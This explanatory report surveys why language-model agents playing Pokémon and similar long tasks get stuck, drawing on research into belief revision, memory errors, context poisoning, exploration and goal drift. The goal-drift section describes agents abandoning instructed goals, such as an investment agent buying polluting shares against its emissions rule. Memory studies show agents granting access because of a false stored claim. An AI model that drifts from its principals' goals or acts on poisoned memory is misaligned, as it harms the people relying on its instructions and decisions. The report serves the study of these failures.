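Ten runs of each task across 15 models produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when the information arrived piece by piece than with the original instruction. With the bulleted list, they were only about 5% lower, so the rewording explains little of the 39% drop.

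The models mostly became less consistent. Their score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Models also scored lower when they attempted an answer early, even though this left them more turns to correct it. In the programming and math tasks, they averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. But the models chose when to answer, so part of the difference could come from the problems rather than the timing.

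A follow-up with two models gives stronger evidence. After the piecemeal conversation, the simulated user repeated all the information in one last message and the model could answer again. The average scores on four of the tasks were:

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
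| One at a time, then all repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The last message contained everything in the bulleted list, but the models scored 14 to 18 points lower than when they saw only the list. The difference must come from the earlier conversation, which included the models' own premature answers. Laban and Hayashi also found that answers grew longer with each attempt, as though the models were adding to their old solutions instead of starting over.

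Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual reading of these results in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user wants, and they report that a method for addressing this problem recovers much of the lost performance. Their explanation fits vague requests better than it fits Pokémon, where Gemini knew it was supposed to get past the guard but was mistaken about the game. However, an agent exploring a game also receives information in pieces and has to act long before it has them all.

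The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current systems would score. The two reasoning models among them, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost about as badly as the others.

### Belief revision in agents

Several 2026 studies look at what agents do with evidence they have gathered themselves. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks in eight fields, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden electrical circuit. They then used a model to label the steps in the agents' records, for example as forming a hypothesis, testing it or updating a belief.

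In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and didn't use it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and in only 26% did it revise one because the evidence had refuted it. These figures probably overstate the problem, since an agent whose first idea is correct has nothing to revise. Ignored evidence was also most common in tasks that mainly require following a known procedure, at 82%, but it still appeared in 60% of the records for tasks that depend on forming and testing hypotheses, the kind most like searching for a hidden key. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, labeled the records, so some labels may be wrong.

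*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gives agents data-analysis tasks with the evidence for the official answer intact, removed or reversed. An agent that relies on the data should change its answer when the data change, so the test doesn't require interpreting the agent's reasoning. When the evidence was reversed, only 61% of runs followed it, and 30% kept the original answer. When the evidence was removed, Claude agents still gave answers that earned 77% of the usual credit. Some of them reported that the data did not support an answer and then gave the official one.

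These agents had not seen the official answer during the task, so they presumably recalled it from training or guessed it from general knowledge. If so, they made the same kind of error as Gemini with the Tea. The number of tasks was small, at most 18 per benchmark for the Claude agents, though the result held in every harness. Some of these agents noticed the contradictory evidence and did nothing about it, which suggests that helping an agent notice such evidence is not enough.

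An agent can also hold a false belief about its own work. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open research problems, describes an agent that kept trusting its own checking program in later reviews. The agent never verified that the program covered the original plan, and the experiments the agent had left out stayed missing.

One proposed remedy is to make the agent write down its beliefs and the reasons for them. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. The paper's protocol requires the agent to tie every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence, and an agent using it completed the full cycle from hypothesis to revised belief. The comparison is slightly biased against the first agent, which may have updated its beliefs without stating it.

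*EvoBelief* (2026) applies a similar idea to beliefs about how an environment works. It stores them outside the model with their evidence, tests new rules before relying on them, and narrows or drops a rule when evidence contradicts it. With such a record, Opus 4.5 could have narrowed its rule about worthless items after it collected the Lift Key, but only if it recognized that the key was an exception.

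### People get stuck too

People also hold on to wrong assumptions in games. One essayist, writing after Opus 4.7's win, describes being stuck for years in *Final Fantasy X*, where one puzzle requires a jump by a character who can't jump anywhere earlier in the game. The player had learned a rule that no longer held, much like the one about worthless items. In a Zelda game, the same player set fire to everything in a dungeon except the stone skeleton that needed burning. People also miss what they aren't looking for. In one psychology experiment, many viewers concentrating on a basketball game did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through it.

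People make similar errors, but someone who is stuck for years usually spends most of that time doing other things and may come back with new ideas. Opus 4.5 searched Silph Co. for hundreds of hours without such a break. When it left Erika's gym for other parts of the game and later returned, it found the tree almost immediately.

Boredom probably also helps people. One viewer was struck by how Claude would stand still and think, move one square, and think again, when a person would have run around trying everything. A bored player can test a belief without doubting it first, and in Silph Co. would probably have picked up the Card Key just because it was there.

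People can also get help from others. The Zelda player eventually found the answer in an online walkthrough. Gemini could consult a critic, but the critic was another copy of Gemini with the same training data, and some of the false beliefs came from the critic.

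## Errors in the agent's own notes and summaries

In the Cinnabar Mansion, the player looks for the Secret Key, which opens the seventh gym. Statues in the building hide switches, and each press opens some barriers and closes others. Claude Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps there, more than twice as many as in Silph Co. That was almost half of the roughly 230,000 steps it had taken by the time it got stuck in Victory Road. Viewers report that it could not connect its switch presses with the state of the barriers, and that it kept making mistakes and recording them in its notes. They thought it eventually found the key by luck.

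Opus 4.5 also struggled in the mansion because it had poor vision and often lost track of where things were. Nobody knows how many of the 112,000 steps were due to the bad notes. But a wrong note can do more harm than a wrong thought, because the agent reads it again after compaction has removed the evidence it was based on.

### How a guess becomes a fact

An invented example, set in the mansion, shows how this can happen:

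1. The agent presses a switch, and in the next screenshot a corridor to the east looks clear.
2. It reasons that the switch probably opened the east barrier. The barrier may have been open already, or the agent may have misread the image.
3. It writes a note: "The switch opens the east barrier."
4. Compaction removes the screenshot and the reasoning. Only the note survives.
5. Hours later, the agent reads the note and plans a route to the east.
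6. It finds the barrier closed, assumes that it pressed the wrong switch, and goes looking for another one.

The agent drops the doubt in step 3 by leaving out "probably". After step 4 it can't recover that doubt, because the note looks the same as one it had carefully checked. Even if the observation was correct, the next press closes the barrier again, so the note is wrong half the time unless it records how the switches were set.

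*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested both the writing and the reading of such claims. The writing test covered mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that use a language model to condense conversations into short facts. In ten test conversations, someone mentioned in passing that a user called Alice had been promoted. Both products turned the remark into a confident statement every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

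Kwon gave five models a memory containing a false claim about Alice and asked them to decide on her access requests. When the memory read "Alice's clearance is admin", every model granted 81% of the requests. Adding that the claim came from a user made a large difference to only one model. When the memory read "Alice is *probably* an admin", the two Claude models granted nothing and the others granted 24% to 40%. The models evidently responded to how confident the sentence sounded and paid little attention to its source, though most treated "reportedly" like a plain statement. Kwon built only a few scenarios, by hand, so the order of the results is more informative than the exact rates.

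Acting on a stored claim can also stop the agent from finding out that the claim is wrong. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this self-reinforcing error. In their example, an agent calls an online service several times, gets no reply, and records that the service has failed. It then avoids the service, so it never learns that the problem was temporary. Opus 4.5's belief about items on the ground lasted for the same reason.

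A note can also undo the slow loss of confidence calculated in the previous section. If compaction clears the history after every ten failures and the note restores the agent's original confidence, that confidence never falls to even odds, however long the agent plays.

### Context poisoning

*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for a severe form of this problem, in which many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, contain misinformation about the state of the game. Undoing it can take a very long time, and meanwhile the model may pursue impossible or irrelevant goals. Gemini once reasoned that a guard blocking an entrance might move if the character entered and left a house.

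Gemini's harness could store the same false claim in many places. Gemini kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with further goals for purposes such as exploration and contingency plans. It also wrote a summary every 100 turns. Earlier summaries stayed in the context, and the harness had them compressed again every 1,000 turns. If Gemini copied a false claim from each summary into the next, ten summaries could contain it before the next compression. This repetition makes the claim look well supported, even if every copy comes from one mistake. Correcting the claim in one place also doesn't remove it from the others.

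The copy of Gemini that acted as critic was supposed to catch hallucinations, but it read the same context as the player, including every place the false claim appeared.

*Gemini 2.5* also attributes one of Gemini's strategies to context poisoning. Instead of walking out of an area, Gemini sometimes made all of the player's Pokémon faint to return to a Pokémon Center, losing half the player's money. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same to get out of Mt. Moon, and Engadget presents this as one of Claude's more novel solutions.

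### Deleted, unread and outdated notes

An agent can also delete correct notes too early. After that escape, Claude deleted its notes on Mt. Moon, which would have been reasonable if it had really made it through the cave. It had not, and it had to go back into the maze without its only record of what it had learned there.

Opus 4.6 lost a useful note without any such misunderstanding. According to a viewer, it had written down what the floor switches in Victory Road look like, which helped it with later boulder puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying up its memory. Opus 4.6 never got out of Victory Road, though the viewer also describes other problems with its strategy, so the lost note may not be the reason.

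Deleting an entry is in one way worse than writing a false one. The agent can discover a false entry during play, as when a barrier recorded as open turns out to be closed, but after a deletion it doesn't know that anything is missing. Keeping old entries in an archive would be a simple safeguard. Liao and colleagues' system does this whenever it updates an entry.

An entry is also useless if the agent doesn't read it. Viewers watching Claude 3.7 Sonnet play liked to guess whether it would look at its notes, and at which part. An agent can also read a note and still not use it. In one Victory Road puzzle, Opus 4.7 had a note and a saved screenshot showing a switch to the left, but it still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

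An entry can also be true when the agent writes it and false when the agent reads it. The obvious solution is to correct the entry when things change, but the news of a change often doesn't mention what it affects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, give an example from their tests:

- In the first session, an agent checks a software library, and it passes. The library uses a certain model, which someone has signed with a certain digital key. The agent stores that the library passed.
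- Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions in passing that the key is no longer valid.
- Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent finds its note that the library passed and publishes it, although the library would now fail the check.

The warning names the key and the request names the library, so searching the notes for one does not find the other. An agent with an ordinary store of facts published 62% of the items that had become invalid in this way. When its window contained nothing about the failed part and it decided from memory alone, it published 645 out of 657. A larger window helped, but the agent still published 25% even when the models that wrote and read the notes could both see the entire store.

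Kwon found the same fault with simpler material. In four conversations, Alice started as an administrator and later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both memory products updated their entry, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the old role with no sign of its age, and the agent wrongly granted 11 requests with one product and 12 with the other. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents notice that a memory has become invalid, argues that most earlier tests only measured whether an agent could recall what it had stored. An agent could do well on those tests by perfectly recalling an outdated note.

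### What happens when mistakes go back into memory

Some agents store whole pieces of past work and use them as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One answers questions about patients by writing code that searches health records, one plans the path of a self-driving car, and one identifies attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent looks up the most similar past tasks and how it handled them.

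The researchers started every agent with 100 or 180 examples and varied what it could add. The scores show the share of tasks that the agent got right:

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All of its work | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

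Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, even though storing everything left them with more than 2,000 examples. This happened because of what Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored one was correct. Two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, behaved similarly.

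A mistake can therefore spread from one task to the next. The agent copies a stored error, stores the result, and has two bad examples to copy next time. To measure this, the researchers ran the driving agent again with the same examples but replaced its own stored answers with correct ones. The agent that stored everything fell further and further behind this error-free version. The agent that stored only work close to the known answer started behind but was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

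The addition experiment by Sinha and colleagues showed that mistakes in a model's context lead to more mistakes. Clearing the context would solve that problem if the agent loaded nothing back from memory. The results of Xiong and colleagues suggest that the same errors can return through memory and continue to affect the agent. However, their agents copied complete solutions, whereas a Pokémon agent mostly reads short statements about the game, which it may doubt more easily.

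### A second model that keeps the notes

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that discover a requirement and later violate it, or see a command fail and try nearly the same one again. The information may still be in the context window, but it no longer affects what the agent does. The researchers call this behavioral state decay.

Their remedy is a second model, the memory agent, that runs alongside the one doing the task. At every step it sees the task description, the last eight messages and a bank of stored entries. It then does two things:

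1. It updates the bank. It can save facts about the task, save what the other agent has tried and how that went, or delete entries that are wrong or out of date. It also keeps a private record of progress.
2. It decides whether anything in the bank should affect the next action. If so, it sends a short reminder. Otherwise it stays silent.

In one test conversation, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed them as a regular member. Without the memory agent, the model accepted the claim and paid compensation. When the memory agent was used, it sent the model a reminder to rely on the records.

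Claude Opus 4.6 served as the memory agent in the main tests, which covered 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 278 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench:

| Test and acting model | Without memory agent | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-Bench, Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

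The gains for Opus 4.6 are small. On Terminal-Bench, the difference is two tasks out of 85, which could easily be chance. Sonnet 4.5 gained more, but it also had help from a stronger model, so better memory may not fully explain its gain.

A further test on τ²-Bench supports this. When the memory agent gave reminders without any stored entries, Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.8%, against 61.2% for the full system in the same comparison, a difference of one conversation. Stored entries did seem to help with airline customers, where the full system scored 78% and the version without them scored 62%, less than Sonnet 4.5 by itself, but there were only 50 of those conversations. There is therefore stronger evidence that a second model helps by watching the work than by keeping notes.

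Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.6% when it was shown the entire bank at every step, which helped less than the reminders did. This fits what viewers saw in Pokémon, where Claude didn't always act on a note that was on screen. The memory agent also made mistakes, sometimes presenting a guess with too much confidence, and such guesses can become false notes.

The system needs an extra call to a leading model at every memory step. A memory agent based on the smaller Qwen3.5-27B made results slightly worse at first. After being trained for the job, it raised another Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks.

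### What the remedies cost

An agent could label notes that sound too certain. Kwon tested this on the access decisions with a label marking the memory as unverified and, separately, with an instruction not to trust it. The table shows the range across models, where "escalating" means passing the decision to someone else.

| How the memory reached the agent | Requests wrongly granted when the memory was false | Requests needlessly escalated when it was true |
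|---|---|---|
| As a plain fact | 77% | 0% |
| With an "unverified" label | 18% to 77% | 0% to 74% |
| With an instruction not to trust it | 0% | 100% |
| With that instruction and a reliable directory to check | 0% | 0% |

The label had no effect on two of the five models, and the instruction prevented mistakes only because the agent stopped deciding anything. Keeping words like "probably" in the note itself worked better than a separate label. However, the agent can't tell a true claim containing "probably" from a false one, so it will also turn down people who should have access.

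The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing each entry with its source, supporting evidence, degree of confidence and history of changes, and keeping raw observations separate from inferences. That separation would have helped in the mansion example, where "the corridor looked clear" was an observation and "the switch opens the barrier" was an inference. But since the models in Kwon's tests mostly ignored the source, recording it may do little unless something else uses it.

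Liao and colleagues store several possible explanations side by side, each with its own probability. If an explanation has probability p and a new observation supports it with strength s, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − s),

up to a maximum of 0.99. Suppose the agent gives a 0.5 probability to the idea that the service has failed for good, and each missing reply supports it with strength 0.4. Three missing replies raise the probability to 0.7, 0.82 and about 0.89. The agent still sees the other explanation, that the service is only busy, and may try again later. Evidence for a competing explanation cuts the first one to 0.25. Liao and colleagues report the best average results among the methods they compared, on questions about long conversations and on household tasks in text.

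However, the formula treats every observation as new evidence, even though three missing replies within a minute probably have the same cause. The method also requires the agent to store more entries and judge how strongly each observation supports them.

Re-checking is the safest remedy when a reliable check exists, as the directory in Kwon's test shows, but some checks take a long time. To find out whether a barrier is open, a Pokémon agent may have to walk a hundred steps to reach it and see which tiles the harness marks as walkable. If the agent re-checked every note this way, it would have little reason to keep notes.

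Wang and colleagues try to limit re-checking to the entries that need it. When their agent stores the result of a check, it also stores links to whatever the result depends on, such as the model and the key in the library example. Before the agent reads an entry, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything the result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the program changes "passed" to "not known". The agent never sees the links, and showing them to the agent was less safe.

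With this system, the agent published 0.3% of the items that had become invalid, compared with 62% before, and it needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding all stored results whenever anything failed was just as safe but required 32% more checks than following the links. The method depends on the agent recording the links. When it learned about the links in a different session from the check, it published 9% to 22% of the invalid items. Another drawback is that once a newer version of some part is on record, the program keeps withdrawing the result, even if the agent has just confirmed it.

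A similar system might have helped in the mansion. If every note about a barrier were linked to the switch positions, pressing a switch could mark all those notes as unknown. Nobody seems to have tried this in a Pokémon harness.

Deleting bad entries takes little computation but requires good judgment. Xiong and colleagues removed examples that the agent had used several times with poor results. When they checked results against known answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model's judgments sometimes led to useful examples being removed. A Pokémon agent has no known answers to check against, and Opus 4.6 relied on its own judgment when it deleted its note on the switches.

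Removing examples that the agent rarely used was less risky. It usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and it always shrank the memory by more than half. But in a long game, an entry that goes unused for days, such as a note about a locked door, can still matter later.

### What good notes made possible

Notes also account for some of the biggest improvements on the Claude stream. Viewers found that once Opus 4.5 had done something and written down how, it could usually do it again, and it routinely repeated routes that earlier Claude models had to rediscover. Viewers had dreaded the Safari Zone, a large area where the player can take only 500 steps per visit. Opus 4.5 used its notes to search it systematically and finished in about 8,000 steps of play, less than a sixth of what Silph Co. had taken.

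When Opus 4.5 had to return for the Gold Teeth much later, its context window contained nothing from the first visit, but it followed its notes on that visit back to the item quickly. Viewers think many earlier models would have been stuck for good at that point.

In Victory Road, Opus 4.7 unnecessarily solved the same boulder puzzles several times, but it got through them efficiently each time by using solutions from its notes.

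## Goal fixation and failure to change strategy

Claude Opus 4.5 spent four days and about 8,000 steps outside Erika's gym. It aimed Cut at the roof instead of the small tree that blocks the way in, kept circling the top of the gym looking for an open path, and tried to walk through walls. Eventually it left for the Rocket Hideout, which the game lets the player do first. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

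A stuck agent has to decide which goal to pursue, which method to use, and when to give up. Opus 4.5 had a sensible goal, since the player needs Erika's badge. Its method was nearly right, because it had the correct move but used it on the wrong thing. Its worst decision was to stay so long. The player has to clear the Rocket Hideout eventually, so Opus 4.5 would have lost almost nothing by leaving after a few hundred steps.

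It is hard to say why the second visit went so well. Nothing in the Hideout teaches the player about the gym. A fresh context window can't be the whole explanation either, because 8,000 steps are far too many for one window, so the harness must have compacted the history many times during those four days. Perhaps each summary repeated the plan to look for an open path until a different goal replaced it. Opus 4.5's expectations also affected what it noticed. It once walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then noticed it minutes later on the way back, after giving up on the path. It may also just have been lucky. Once inside the gym, it needed a few more hours to notice the trees around Erika.

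### Pursuing the wrong goal

The early Claude run that ended at Bill, which Engadget counts among Claude's more promising runs, failed because Claude chose the wrong goal. Bill lives at the end of a route north of Cerulean City, but the way onward leads south, through a house whose door a police officer blocks until the player has helped Bill. An agent that keeps trying to go south can search around that house indefinitely. It has to stop trying to get past the officer for a while and go north to talk to Bill, which Claude never did.

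Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly lost battles on purpose to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave it still needed to cross. After its Pokémon fainted there once and it woke up at a Pokémon Center, Claude listed the cave as cleared. Whenever it was inside again, it concluded that it had turned back by mistake and needed to leave, and it wrote itself a file on how to do so by losing a battle. The method always seemed to work because each defeat returned Claude to the same Pokémon Center. It then looked for a road to Cerulean City that does not exist on that side and wandered back into the cave. One viewer counted at least eight deliberate defeats in a row. The copy of Claude that acted as critic also insisted that Claude had already crossed the cave.

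An agent normally has a reason to drop a method when it fails, but fainting succeeded every time by Claude's own measure, because it got Claude out of the Mt. Moon cave. Fainting once can be a reasonable way to leave a maze. Claude got stuck because it never checked whether the Pokémon Center it returned to was the one it had used before entering the cave. It eventually got through Mt. Moon after a little under three days.

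### Goals that look close, and Gemini's "panic"

Models are more likely to fixate on one method in some places in the game. *Gemini 2.5* describes "topological traps," where the goal appears nearby but the only route to it starts with a long detour. In one part of the Rocket Hideout, an item and the correct staircase both lie to the south, and the player can reach them only by going the long way around. In Victory Road, the player has to push a boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left, past other puzzles, ladders and exits to the south. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled in several such places. Opus 4.5 got stuck near the elevator in a similar way.

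Gemini could find these routes. When the main agent handed the whole Rocket Hideout puzzle to its pathfinder, a second copy of the same model, the pathfinder solved it in one attempt. It seems to have succeeded because it planned the entire route in advance, whereas an agent that chooses one move at a time has to accept several moves that take it away from the goal.

The team also describes a pattern it calls "agent panic". When the Pokémon were low on health or on power points, which limit how often they can use their moves, Gemini kept repeating in its reasoning that it had to heal them or escape from the dungeon at once. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse, and it went for stretches of play without using the pathfinder. This happened often enough for viewers in the Twitch chat to point it out. Healing was a sensible goal, but the pathfinder was probably the quickest way to reach a healing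 station.

*Gemini 2.5* says that some situations caused the model to "simulate" panic, but it reports only a correlation that people noticed while watching. The team did not measure an emotion, and the paper doesn't count how often the pathfinder went unused at high and low health. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* objects to the word "panic" because it makes the model sound human, and suggests that Gemini may have been copying patterns from its training data. The explanation may also be more ordinary, since Pokémon tend to run low on health deep inside difficult dungeons, where Gemini would play worse anyway. Someone could test this by loading the same saved game with different health values and counting the calls to the pathfinder.

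### Experiments on exploration

Opus 4.5 could have left the gym after an hour, and Claude could have tried another way out of Mt. Moon. In both cases the agent kept using what it knew and explored too little. Researchers study the trade-off between exploring and using what is already known with the multi-armed bandit, a game named after slot machines. The agent chooses among several buttons that each give a reward with a different probability, and it learns about a button only by pressing it.

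In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%. In more than 60% of its runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and then never returned to it, even when the game lasted 500 rounds.

A simple calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an agent presses each button once and from then on always chooses the one with the best average so far:

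1. The best button fails to pay on its first press with probability 0.4.
2. At least one of the other four pays with probability 1 − 0.6^4 ≈ 0.87.
3. If both happen, the best button has an average of zero. The agent moves to a button that has paid, whose average can shrink but never reach zero, so it never tries the best button again.

The probability of both is 0.4 × 0.87, or about 35%. The best button can also give a reward at first and fall behind later. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated this greedy rule, 48% of runs had no presses of the best button in the second half of the game.

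GPT-4 did not follow the greedy rule exactly, but it got stuck in much the same way. It avoided this only with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and included a table of each button's average, calculated by ordinary software. Removing the table raised the share of runs in which GPT-4 ignored the best button throughout the second half from 3% to 12%. Some other prompts led to the opposite failure, in which GPT-4 kept pressing all the buttons about equally often.

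Short tests can hide the problem. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 earned more in its median run with the basic prompt than with the successful one, because an agent that commits early doesn't use any presses to test alternatives. Each prompt had only ten runs, but the same thing could easily happen in a game, where the harm from fixation appears long after the decision.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models, which are much smaller than the models in the streamed playthroughs. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the two larger versions tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. The smallest version mostly repeated whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if that action gave low rewards. The largest version mostly didn't do this, but it still favored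 the best button it had found so far.

In another test, the largest model had to work out which button a standard exploration algorithm would press, and then press it. Its calculation was right 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed the recommended button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (64% in the paper's introduction). Opus 4.5 similarly knew that Cut was involved at the gym but kept looking for an open path.

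Reinforcement learning made the smallest model try more buttons, and a bonus for untried buttons helped further. Having the agent press every button once at the start worked best, and the largest model then played almost as well as the standard algorithm. Although a Pokémon player can't try everything, it can often try everything within reach, and viewers think Opus 4.7 succeeded partly because it did this.

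### Do newer models explore more?

The bandit experiments used old or small models, but the problem also appears in more recent systems. *OdysseyArena* (2026) reviews 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview at long tasks in which an agent has to discover the rules for itself. In 38 of them, the agent settled on a poor strategy too early and did not test alternatives systematically. In 13, it repeated invalid actions despite feedback that they were invalid, and in 27, it failed to use information it had collected. Some attempts had more than one of these faults.

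An agent can also fixate on a partner. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds handing work to one of two other agents, one of which was better. In most of the 30 runs, they chose the same partner in nearly every round, and in many runs it was the worse one.

Early commitment matters more in some tasks than in others. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts failed research attempts by the earliest mistake the agent could not recover from. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, about 78% of failures began with a bad choice of search direction. On GAIA, only around 6% did, and agents more often went wrong when they put the answer together. Pokémon seems closer to BrowseComp, because several directions usually look plausible and only one advances the game.

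*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares 175 people with 50 runs each of five models on a task where players choose their own goals. A player picks one of six potions, guesses its ingredients and their order, and learns whether the guess was right. People gradually explored and learned different recipes, whereas most models either kept brewing one potion they had solved or did badly throughout. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. However, the players did not know that they would later be tested on all the recipes, and repeating one solved potion is the best strategy for a player who only wants correct brews. The result therefore partly shows that people are curious without a reward.

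Models may explore so little partly because of their training data. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) examined the expert examples that developers use to train agents for text environments and found that only 0.10% of the actions were exploratory. Such examples show someone who already knows where to go. Later reinforcement learning did not fix the lack of exploration, because a model that almost never explores has few chances to learn that exploring helps.

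### Do failed attempts make an agent stay?

People sometimes continue with a bad plan because they have already put a lot into it, which psychologists call the sunk-cost effect. An agent that has circled a gym for four days may be doing the same. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with questions about fictional people and events, whose answers the agents had to find in small collections of documents. Before an agent started, the researchers gave it a history of ten search steps that had led nowhere or, for comparison, a neutral history of the same length and form. They then recorded whether the agent switched to a more productive line of search in its remaining 12 searches or document openings.

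With the neutral history, eight of the nine models switched every time. With the dead end in their history, most switched less often. The experiment also had a separate part in which a user suggested a wrong answer at the start. Results for five of the models, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Drop in switching after a dead end | Drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | none |
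| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

Opus 5 was not misled by the wrong suggestion but was slower to leave a dead end, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly the reverse. A model that resists one kind of fixation can still be prone to another. The effect on the leading models is modest, since Opus 5 still switched about 85% of the time. But ten steps are very few compared with 8,000, so the experiment can't show whether the effect keeps growing.

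Describing the failed work in the history as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. This is evidence against sunk cost in the human sense, where people want to justify their own decisions. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) likewise found no sunk-cost effect in tests of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on short written scenarios. The failed work seems to influence the agent simply because it is in the context, much like the wrong solutions in *Contextual Drag*.

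Some agents don't act on their own judgment that a method is useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents had a search tool that kept failing and a slower backup that worked. Two Qwen3 models usually switched to the backup within four actions. But two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were no more likely to leave the failing tool when they judged its results useless.

### Goal drift

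An agent can also drift from a goal it should keep. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as a tendency to depart from the original goal when other goals compete with it, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end. For example, an agent that manages investments and has instructions to reduce emissions can drift through action, by buying shares in polluting companies because they are profitable. It can also drift through inaction, by failing to sell shares it bought in an earlier phase after being told to return to its environmental goal. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), drift through inaction is more common.

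The second kind looks a lot like fixation, because the agent keeps pursuing a temporary goal after the reason for it has gone, much as Claude kept trying to get out of Mt. Moon. The causes may also overlap. Arike and colleagues found that all of their agents drifted more in long tasks where they had to adapt and something pushed them toward another goal. They link this to the agents' growing tendency to continue patterns as the context gets longer.

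Later work has looked at what makes drift more likely. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow through several steps of work. It found that violations depended on how well the rule fit the model's own values, how strongly the environment pushed against it, and how much context had accumulated. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models mostly kept their goal under pressure but often started to drift when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

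Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Drift No More?*. In the conversations they studied, drift leveled off instead of growing without limit, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. For a game agent, it matters which goal the reminder names. A reminder to finish the game might have helped Opus 4.5 leave the gym, but a reminder to find the path into the gym would probably have kept it there longer.

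### When switching makes things worse

According to a viewer who compared the runs, Opus 4.7 changed course more readily than earlier Claude models and often left a dungeon as soon as it ran into difficulty, though another viewer thought it was slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6. Leaving helped in Silph Co., where it could not work out how to use the Card Key at first but did on a later visit. Elsewhere it lost time walking back and forth between dungeons that it could have finished one after the other.

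The clearest case is Rock Tunnel, which is dark unless the player uses the move Flash. When Opus 4.7 had trouble there, it left to get Flash, which involves catching ten kinds of Pokémon, finding the person who gives out the move, and teaching it to a Pokémon that can learn it. But Claude's harness already marks which tiles the character can walk on, even in the dark, so Flash made no difference. Opus 4.7 had no more trouble in the tunnel than earlier models did, and the viewer thinks it should have kept going.

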